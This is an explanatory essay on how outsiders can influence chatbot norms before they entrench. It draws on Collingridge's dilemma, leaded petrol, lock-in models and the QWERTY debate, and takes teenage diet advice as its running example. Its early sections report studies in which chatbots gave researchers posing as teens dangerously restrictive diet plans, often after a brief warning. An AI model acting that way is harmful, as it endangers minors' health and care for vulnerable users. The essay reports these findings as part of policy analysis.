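# When outsiders can still shape the values of AI: entrenchment, timing and the record of social media governance

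## What outside influence on AI values means

Outside influence on AI values is the effort by people who neither own nor build an AI system to change how it behaves. Outsiders include users, parents, campaign groups, researchers, business customers, courts and governments. "Values" here mostly refers to concrete decisions, such as whether a chatbot refuses a request or when it tells someone to see a doctor. An AI norm is a settled rule or habit for making such decisions. It may be found in a company document, the trained model, a product's default settings or a statute. A value input is any attempt by outsiders to influence an AI norm, whether or not it succeeds.

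In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) tested the free versions of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked each one, in Turkish, for three-day weight-loss plans for four fictional fifteen-year-olds, two overweight and two obese. On average, the chatbots' plans provided about 695 kilocalories a day less than a dietitian's plans for the same teenagers, even though the dietitian had already cut roughly 500 a day for the two obese profiles. The study used 2025 models and compared their plans with only one dietitian's menus, so the exact size of the shortfall is not very reliable.

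Better arithmetic would help, but someone first has to decide whether the chatbot should write the plan at all. It could write one, give general advice without numbers, ask some questions first, or send the teenager to a parent or a doctor. Each of these is a possible norm, and sensible people disagree about them. A clinician who treats eating disorders may want no numbers anywhere in the conversation. A family that can't get an appointment with a dietitian, which Bilen and colleagues describe as a common problem in many countries, may want a usable menu.

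### Who the outsiders are and what they can offer or withhold

An outside stakeholder is a person or organization affected by a technology that they neither own nor build. Users are by far the largest group, and they can withdraw their business by cancelling a subscription, switching to a rival or no longer using the product. They also give feedback, for instance through the thumbs-down button under each of Claude's answers. A fifteen-year-old on a free account has little business to withdraw, which is one reason other people tend to speak for teenagers.

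Campaign groups and journalists exert influence by drawing public attention. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, posed as thirteen-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the chatbot produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story PBS published as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed plan anyway.

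Researchers and professional bodies have expertise that a company may lack and can ask for. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the company's rules for users under 18. Business customers and investors have influence through money, as advertisers do on social media. A school district that buys a chatbot for its pupils can write its own conditions into the contract.

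Courts, legislators and regulators hold legal power, but private people can prompt them to use it. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* links those under-18 rules to growing pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents, and to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides.

Companies have very different obligations to these groups. A company must follow binding input, such as a court order or a statute, but may ignore advisory input. The psychologists' review was advisory because OpenAI asked for it and had no obligation to adopt any of it. The distinction describes only the company's obligation, since in practice a company may adopt advice eagerly and delay complying with a law.

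### How a company sets a chatbot's conduct

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. In the first stage of learning, called pretraining, the developer (the company that builds the model) has it guess the next word across a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch to improve later guesses. Whatever that text contains about dieting, from hospital leaflets to crash-diet forums, can affect what the model learns. The choice of training data may therefore alter a model's answers, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*.

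A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer or decline questions. The developer shapes its behaviour through post-training, which involves showing the model examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its attempts, and rewarding the kinds of answers that score well. A reviewer might give a low score to a reply that gives the fifteen-year-old a severe calorie target and a higher score to one that asks what prompted the question. Post-training changes the model itself, so its effects carry over to every product that uses the model.

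Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, and larger developers write their decisions down in a model specification, an account of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with an overview of goals, mainly for human readers, and the rest is direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company separates hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, from defaults, which they can. Refusing to help with a bomb is a hard rule, while tone is a default, so users can generally have the model roast them if they ask. OpenAI also adds safeguards for teenagers, which it says guide the model to take extra care with body image and disordered eating.

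Anthropic similarly calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, to generate artificial training examples and to rank the model's answers.

A specification is still a statement of intent. OpenAI usually writes its own up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It says the two diverge because training may lag behind a new rule, may teach something that conflicts with it, and can never cover every situation. A campaign group could therefore get a sentence about teenage dieting added to the document and see no change in the chatbot's answers for a while. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text, with public feedback as one input among several. *Let the Public Govern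 AI*, from CDDRL, a Stanford centre that studies democracy, is more critical of the general situation, saying that small groups of the same people frequently set the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors.

Developers can also steer a finished model without retraining it by using a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude receives one before any conversation on its website. The version of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, applies to the dieting teenager. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for food or exercise anywhere else in the conversation, even to encourage healthier goals. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these prompts, noted that earlier versions had not mentioned disordered eating by name.

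That instruction covers Anthropic's own website and mobile apps but not the API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. A diet app running on the same model would lack the instruction unless the app's maker wrote something like it. Such businesses write their own standing instructions, and under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, these take precedence over a user's wishes when the two conflict. OpenAI's example is a maths tutor that gives a pupil hints but withholds the solution. A business could similarly instruct a homework helper not to discuss diets at all.

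Companies surround the model with usage policies, which are rules for the people using it, and product features. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be 18 or over, so the fifteen-year-old should not have an account there. OpenAI admits users from 13. In December 2025 it was beginning to introduce software that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage rules when the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI has also released safety policies that other businesses can adopt. One covers "harmful body ideals and behaviors", according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Businesses can give it to a separate model that screens messages.

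Law affects all of these layers, but mostly indirectly. A legislature can require a company to protect minors, and a court can make it pay damages, but engineers and policy staff then have to turn the duty into training data, standing instructions or an age check. Sometimes a lawsuit seems to prompt a change without any ruling. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing lyrics to Claude's standing instructions within days of news that two music publishers were suing it. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but that is an inference from the timing. Outsiders also see only part of what steers Claude, because Anthropic leaves some of these instructions unpublished.

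### Platforms, content moderation and entrenchment

Much of the evidence about outside pressure on technology companies comes from an older product, the social media platform. A platform is an online service, such as Facebook or Reddit, that hosts its users' posts and sets rules for them. Content moderation means applying those rules by deciding which posts to remove, label, show to fewer people or leave alone.

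When a fifteen-year-old gets a diet tip on a social media platform, it comes from another user, and the company decides whether the video stays up and who sees it. Critics have faulted TikTok and other platforms for allowing posts that promote crash dieting (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025, *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*). When the tip comes from a chatbot, the company's own model writes it. The concern for the teenager is the same, but platform rules govern how a company handles users' posts, while chatbot rules govern what its model writes.

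Both products can undergo entrenchment, which means that other things come to depend on a choice, making it slow and expensive to change. Suppose a developer lets its model give calorie targets to anyone who does not mention an illness. In the first month, reversing that might take a new instruction and some retraining. Three years later, fitness apps may rely on the targets, schools may have signed contracts based on them, and millions of people may expect an instant answer. The rule would then be harder to change, even if its wording and its merits were the same as when it was adopted.

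### Social media since 1996

In February 1996 the United States enacted the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 of the act shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and the large platforms grew under that protection. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube and Reddit in 2005, and Twitter in 2006. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

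In the early 2010s, including during the Arab Spring, many people celebrated social media as a force for democracy. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) describes how opinion turned in the middle and later years of the decade. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Russia interfered in elections, and people used the platforms to incite violence in Myanmar and Kenya. By 2018 the backlash was known as the techlash. In 2017 Germany had passed NetzDG, a law against illegal online speech that Vykhrest, who once worked on safety at TikTok, calls excessively blunt. That same year, after years of Islamic State material on their services, large platforms set up a joint body to share digital fingerprints of terrorist content.

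Broader statutes followed, including the European Union's Digital Services Act in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023. In December 2025 Australia began requiring the major platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. But some norms weakened. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

### Chatbots from November 2022 to December 2026

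OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 100 million people were using it within two months. Companies began consulting the public on AI behaviour soon afterwards. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore on the consultations that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2023 and Meta ran in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024.

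Between December 2023 and January 2024, in an early look at the dieting teenager, Sheen and colleagues ran scripts for ten invented adolescents, aged 10 or 15, through free versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Those models are now long out of date. Both chatbots readily gave advice on food and exercise and discouraged drastic steps, but they rarely asked questions. They recommended trusted adults and health professionals without pointing to regulated services such as Britain's NHS.

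The pace picked up in the second half of 2025. CCDH published its test in August, and OpenAI added its under-18 principles in December. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The instruction on disordered eating followed in April. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now" appeared in July, signed by over 200 researchers in economics and AI, including 17 Nobel prizewinners.

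*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites OpenAI's own research on this problem. About one in twelve weekly users pays for a subscription.

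### Timing and means

This history raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is when people outside a company can still change a norm. Early on, nobody knows which norms will matter, and by the time people know, much may depend on the old ones, a difficulty David Collingridge described in 1980. The second is which kinds of pressure, from user protests to statutes, have in fact changed a norm. A rule on teenage dieting might be easy to alter this month but stay as it is because nobody with influence over the company asks for a change. A well-funded campaign with the law on its side might arrive after a thousand apps have come to rely on the rule.

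## Collingridge's dilemma and his remedies

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in England, asked in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* how a society can steer technologies it does not yet understand. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, quotes Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, the technology is entrenched.

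Collingridge's main example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was fairly easy to change how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later those effects were well known, but whole economies had grown up around the car. Collingridge called the early difficulty of predicting a technology's effects the "prediction horn" of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of changing the technology the "control horn".

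Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power: a technology has an early and a late phase, the facts about its harms arrive late, and those who want to control it lose the ability to do so as it spreads. They also note that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean. This is a practical problem with chatbots. In December 2026 ChatGPT is four years old, but the model behind it may be a few months old and a line in its standing instructions may be a week old.

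### What people knew about leaded petrol

Collingridge listed lead in petrol among the things nobody could have foreseen in 1908. By the 1920s, when General Motors proposed the additive to improve engine performance, the harm was much easier to foresee. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* describes deaths at several of the plants that made it, and workers who hallucinated insects so often that one site became known as "the house of butterflies". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, said that the widespread use of leaded petrol would be a catastrophic mistake. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* reports that they also insisted alternatives existed, which Kettering, head of research at General Motors, denied. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many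 experts repeated the warning at a one-day hearing in 1925. Leaded petrol spread across the world anyway, and governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

The early knowledge was real but open to dispute, because the factory workers had handled concentrated lead, while motorists would burn petrol containing roughly one part in a thousand. Firmer evidence came half a century later, when Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from thousands of children. In his history of the campaign against leaded petrol, Sutton says that children in areas with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and that the more exposed children averaged four IQ points lower. When the results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to drop or delay planned legislation.

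Leaded petrol became easier to replace partly because of the catalytic converter, a device containing platinum that burns up carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in a car's exhaust. Lead disabled the converter, as Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains. Once converters became standard, carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel, whatever they thought about children's health.

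This case is discouraging for outsiders. Hamilton and Henderson spoke early and identified the harm correctly, but they still lost because nothing obliged the companies to listen. Acting early may avoid the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched, but it does not give anyone influence over the companies.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge gave much of his attention to remedies, but most people who cite him discuss only the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed his work as a whole and found that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with its arguments.

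Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. In standard decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and chooses the option with the best average result. Collingridge thought that people developing a new technology cannot even list all the outcomes. He called this ignorance, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, and that the best anyone can do is look for its errors. It then makes sense to choose options partly for how easy they are to reverse.

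Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people can discover its mistakes quickly and correct them at little expense. (AI safety writers use "corrigible" to describe a system that accepts correction from people.) The two main quantities are control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken, and response time, which is how long the remedy takes to work after someone finds the mistake. When nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because abandoning it wastes less money.

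He also advised keeping options open. A country that generates electricity in many small plants of different kinds can drop one kind if it turns out badly, whereas a country with a few huge stations of one design cannot. Small plants do, however, give up some economies of scale. Relatedly, he advised choosing designs that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice costs only a little more than the right one would have. Suppose a town can't tell whether its school population will grow. If it rents temporary classrooms, it loses little either way, but a new building could stand half empty for thirty years.

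Genus and Stirling also distinguish corrigibility, which concerns particular errors, from controllability, which concerns whether the wider public can change a technology's direction, and at what cost and speed. A technology can be corrigible without being controllable. For example, an AI company might correct a dangerous diet plan within a day of a newspaper story and still give outsiders no say in whether its chatbot writes diet plans for teenagers at all.

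Flexibility costs money, and Croy doubts that anyone could know how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes that a flexible design guards against may also be rare or trivial, and in an emergency, such as the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be reasonable. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right, because engineers generally know how long a power station takes to build before they build it, but they must still decide how much to pay for a shorter wait. Croy suggests, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects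 of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

### The hedging circle

Collingridge's study of energy forecasting shows how sensible planners can lock themselves in by being careful. They have to decide now how many power stations a country will need by the time the stations are built. They usually fear power cuts from too little capacity more than idle equipment from too much, so they assume generous growth in the economy and in demand, and build enough to meet it.

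The new capacity then raises the demand that the planners were forecasting, because households and firms adjust to plentiful electricity, for instance by installing electric heating. The rise appears to confirm the generous forecast. A shortage would now do more damage, because more people rely on electricity, so the planners have even more reason to forecast high next time. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

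Genus and Stirling explain that the circle also distorts the comparison between technologies. Planners judge the harm from a mistake by the failure to meet demand, which they have forecast generously. Building more large stations therefore looks safer than relying on energy efficiency or small local generators, even though earlier building partly created the high demand.

Slow construction makes this worse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that demand is 100 units and could grow by 2 to 5 per cent a year. If a station takes ten years to build, planners must prepare for demand of between 122 and 163 units, and a cautious planner will build for something near the top of that range. If it takes two years, the range is only 104 to 110. Planners can then use a lower forecast, because they could make up a shortfall before it did much harm. A variety of quick-to-build sources, together with measures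 to reduce demand, is therefore a way out of the circle.

### Four signs of an inflexible technology

Collingridge wanted signs that people could check before committing to a technology. He settled on four and applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

- **Long lead time.** The technology takes years to plan and build, so the first real evidence about how it performs arrives after much of the money has gone.
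- **Large unit size.** Each unit is a big share of the whole. Nobody can try a small one first, and closing one leaves a large gap.
- **Capital intensity.** Most of the cost comes at the start and is lost if the owner changes course.
- **Dependence on special infrastructure.** The technology needs supporting equipment that has few other uses, so abandoning it means abandoning that too.

Such technologies may be cheap to run once they work, but a wrong decision is expensive to correct because response times are long and control costs are high. In AI, the signs are present at some levels and absent at others. A large data centre for training models seems to have all four, while a paragraph in a company's model specification has none.

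Collingridge thought nuclear power illustrated his dilemma best, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, calls the management of its dangers a success. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. The article attributes the success to backup safety systems and the small number of reactors, run by competent organizations that could learn from one another's failures.

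This is good evidence that an inflexible technology can be operated safely. It is weaker evidence against Collingridge, whose four signs measure how hard it is to reverse a decision. A country that regretted its reactors because they were too expensive would still have found them very hard to give up.

### Competition and expert dogmatism

A technology can go uncorrected even when it is technically easy to change. Collingridge partly blamed competition. Rival firms or countries often become so sure of where a technology is heading that they compete only to get there faster. They all improve the same design, alternatives are neglected, and influential people stop asking whether the goal is a good one. A company that paused to explore a different approach would be the only one to lose ground.

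Collingridge called the other obstacle dogmatism, meaning the ways people with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. In his account, experts play a large part in this because big organizations and governments commission much of their work. He thought such experts tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Genus and Stirling list three conditions that he said kept expert bias hidden: some interests can afford far more expertise than others, official secrecy protects key facts from challenge, and a few people may come to dominate a field.

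Collingridge's example of a dominated field was the study of lead in the environment, where Robert Kehoe was the leading scientific authority in the 1930s. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol. His findings came to determine the official limit for safe exposure to lead, and the limit was wrong. Such a mistake is especially hard to correct, because the person best placed to find it is the one who made it, and others use his figure to decide whether there is a problem.

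Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, so long as they kept to scientific standards and somebody could challenge them. Critics of leaded petrol might have exposed the error decades earlier with a laboratory and budget like Kehoe's. The same reasoning favours giving outside researchers the money and access to test chatbots, instead of relying on the developers' safety reports.

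### Objections and replies

Several critics say that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate things, with society trying to control technology from outside. Liebert and Schmidt compare his viewpoint to that of an engineer describing a machine tool. They would count researchers, along with politicians and others, among the people who shape a technology, and would work on its purposes while research is still under way. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive but largely fair, because he did connect inflexible technologies with the closed dealings between policymakers and large firms that promoted them. The criticism still partly applies to AI companies, where employees often share the worries of outside critics and can act on them from inside.

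Genus and Stirling's own criticism is harder to answer. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but he never explained how to identify them in advance or how they would gain real influence against powerful interests. He came closest in 1992, when he described trial and error among "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". This would be a good arrangement, but he did not explain how weak groups would obtain a veto. Genus and Stirling think later approaches have not solved the problem either, including constructive technology assessment, the Dutch method of bringing affected groups into design. In the case of social media, groups have gained influence by very different routes, from advertising boycotts to legislation, mostly without being invited.

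Another difficulty is that a technology may change the values people use to judge it. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display, and traced how people worked out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device. If a technology can change what people mean by privacy, then early on they don't know its effects or the standard by which they will later judge them. For example, a teenager who has always been able to ask a chatbot about food may see no problem in an answer that worries today's clinicians.

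Collingridge has a partial defence, since he wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as debate was possible, and ongoing scrutiny can take account of changed values. But he also hoped that opposing experts could find common ground in shared "background values", and those may be shifting too. Kudina and Verbeek recommend a modest kind of anticipation, watching how people's values change as a technology is introduced.

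Nordmann thinks the search for the right moment to intervene is misguided. At that moment, people would already have to know enough about distant effects to choose among them. In his view no such moment exists, because people can act only in the present, where they can solve problems, try things out, observe the results and adjust. He acknowledges that Collingridge wanted something similar, a form of ongoing control that did not depend on knowing the future. His objection therefore applies mostly to later readers who treated the dilemma as a puzzle about timing. It also bears on the question of when outsiders can still influence AI, which is unlikely to have a single date as its answer. The answer will probably depend on how easily people can reverse each choice.

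Adam Thierer, of the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes the most direct challenge to early action. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he reads the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies while they are young. He connects it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as restricting an innovation until its developers can prove it harmless. His examples include a 2014 article urging governments to regulate artificial intelligence "early and often". He complains that such calls rarely come with a detailed plan, and that when they do, the plan targets harms that may never happen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a related argument from Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, that policy guided by fear of the worst case makes innovation less likely. Thierer prefers soft law, meaning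 guidance and voluntary standards, and trusts societies to adapt and "muddle through".

This reading of Collingridge is mostly wrong. He thought early predictions were unreliable, so he could hardly have wanted governments to ban things on the strength of them. He also drew heavily on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose best-known essay is "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959). Collingridge and Thierer agree that societies learn by trial and error, but they disagree about whether people must take care beforehand to keep the errors small and reversible. Leaded petrol suggests that they must, since the companies that profited from it fought hard to keep it. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, adds a political objection, treating permissionless innovation as one of the habits of mind that keep the public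 from having a say in technology.

A form of Thierer's worry remains, however. Even Liebert and Schmidt, who are much more sympathetic to Collingridge, concede that taking his criteria seriously might mean that nobody develops new technologies any more. Late correction has also worked better than the dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Advocates of control tended to lose the first round or two and win later, as the damage grew and engineers showed that remedies were affordable.

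According to the article, this success came mostly where scientists already understood how the harm arose, as with exhaust fumes, and it counts as success only if the damage in the meantime was reversible. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. A chatbot's advice to a dieting fifteen-year-old appears hard to control for both reasons, because the harm depends on what the teenager does with the answer and the same model also writes essays, code and recipes.

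## How early choices lock in, and what waiting costs

Collingridge listed signs that a technology will be hard to change. In the 1980s, economists explained how a choice can become hard to change even when nobody intends it and everyone chooses sensibly. In this process, which they call lock-in, early adoption makes one option increasingly hard to leave, even if another would have been better. Lock-in depends on increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive.

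Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses an urn to illustrate how early choices lock in. The urn starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. A hundred runs would probably give a hundred different mixtures, because the first few draws are mostly luck and affect the result most. Within any one run, however, the mixture settles down as the urn fills, because each new ball changes the proportions less.

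### Four sources of lock-in

Pierson, a political scientist, adopts four sources of increasing returns that the economist W. Brian Arthur identified. All four could affect a company that builds a diet app on another firm's chatbot model.

Set-up costs are what people spend before they get any benefit. An app maker that has paid for screens and tests designed around the model's calorie targets gets more from that money by keeping the targets than by starting again. Learning effects arise because people get better at using what they have. The app's staff learn which requests produce usable menus, and much of that knowledge would be worthless if the model stopped giving numbers.

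Coordination effects occur when an option becomes more useful as other people adopt it. More cars on the road encouraged investment in filling stations and repair shops, which attracted more drivers. If most diet apps exchange calorie targets in one format, a new app has a reason to use it too. Finally, people try to back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson calls this adaptive expectations. An app maker that expects every rival to offer instant diet plans may add them before finding out whether its customers want them.

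Outsiders would probably need a different remedy for each source. A long notice period could let app makers recover their set-up costs before a new rule applies. Expectations may change much sooner if a regulator announces a rule and people believe it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur used a simple model to show how chance can decide which technology wins. He had set out the assumptions in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks technology A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gets a base payoff plus a bonus, r, for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

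For someone who prefers A, call the base payoff a from technology A and b from technology B, where a is larger. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, this person compares:

- payoff from A = a + r × nA
- payoff from B = b + r × nB

For someone who naturally prefers A, B is the better choice once its lead in adopters, nB − nA, is greater than (a − b)/r. If a is 10, b is 6 and r is 0.02, the preference for A is worth 4 units and each adopter in B's lead offsets 0.02 of it, so this person chooses B once it leads by more than 200 adopters. People who prefer B would choose it anyway, so from then on every newcomer picks B and its lead can only grow.

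If the people who prefer B have the mirror image of these payoffs, the lead moves up and down at random, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, until one technology is more than 200 adopters ahead. With these numbers, that takes about 40,000 adopters on average. If the bonus were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 20 adopters and the average to about 400. How long a choice stays open therefore depends heavily on how much people gain from doing what others do. A small early advantage also has a large effect. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses the contest as a "gambler's ruin" problem, and by that method a head start of 100 adopters gives a technology about a 75 per cent chance of taking the whole market.

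The winning technology may not be the better one, and correcting a mistake gets more expensive as the lead grows. When B leads by 250, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would persuade the next person who prefers A to choose it. When B leads by 1,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 16 units. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to support it from the start. He was less hopeful about subsidies to keep both technologies going, since a small one would not revive the loser and a large one could drive out the winner.

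Nobody in the model can wait or change their mind, and no company owns a technology and can cut its price to attract customers, as AI companies can. The bonus also grows without limit, and Arthur acknowledged that both technologies may survive if it levels off. In the example above, a bonus that stopped growing at 3 units could never outweigh a preference worth 4. These differences matter for chatbots, because an ordinary user can try a rival in a minute and may gain little from other people's choices. An app maker with code, contracts and trained staff would probably lose much more by switching.

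### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early machine because its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, kept clashing. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

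David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Typists learned the keyboard most offices had, so offices kept buying it. Rival manufacturers adopted the layout because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. David thought the industry had standardized on the wrong system. As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s. He said they had shown that faster typing on it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

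*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy test in which 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on the Dvorak layout, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was serving in the Navy at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

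In 1956, Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University led a better-controlled government study. Ten typists who switched to the Dvorak layout needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also getting extra training. The government kept QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). Dvorak's supporters have not accepted the findings. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, they accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Strong.

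The criticism of the Navy study is convincing, and it removes the best evidence for David's argument. Strong's study is less decisive than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. It involved only 20 typists, all of whom already knew QWERTY, and mainly tested whether retraining them was worthwhile. It found that retraining was not worthwhile, as lock-in would also predict. Strong's results also suggested that QWERTY would be faster in the long run, which would count against David, but the sample is very small for that conclusion.

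*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) defends Sholes's QWERTY layout. On his machine, neighbouring typebars jammed when struck in succession, so he needed to assign them letters that rarely occur together in English. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, Kay had earlier found only 146 letter pairs that would strike neighbouring typebars with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor an inferior standard for its time. They also deny that its survival is a case of lock-in, since computer users can rearrange their keys with software and hardly any do.

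The count is good evidence that QWERTY suited the typewriters of the 1870s, but it doesn't explain why people still use the layout on machines without typebars. Software makes it easy to change the keys, but David's argument was about the cost of retraining typists, which remains. Galbraith and Kay's stronger point is that the other layouts are at best slightly better, so few people have much reason to switch.

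The dispute shows how hard it is to prove lock-in. An old choice may survive because switching is hard or because it suits people, so its survival is not enough. A convincing case needs evidence that an alternative would be better and that the difficulty of switching prevents the change. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) set a stricter test, which is whether markets stay with a wrong choice even when people could readily know that it is wrong. A campaigner who says that chatbots are locked in to writing instant diet plans would have to rule out that most users simply like them.

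Railways are a somewhat clearer example. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, new lines nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers favoured a different one. This suggests that the need to connect outweighed the engineers' judgement of the gauge itself, though their preference does not prove that another gauge would have been better overall.

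### Why rules may be harder to reverse than products

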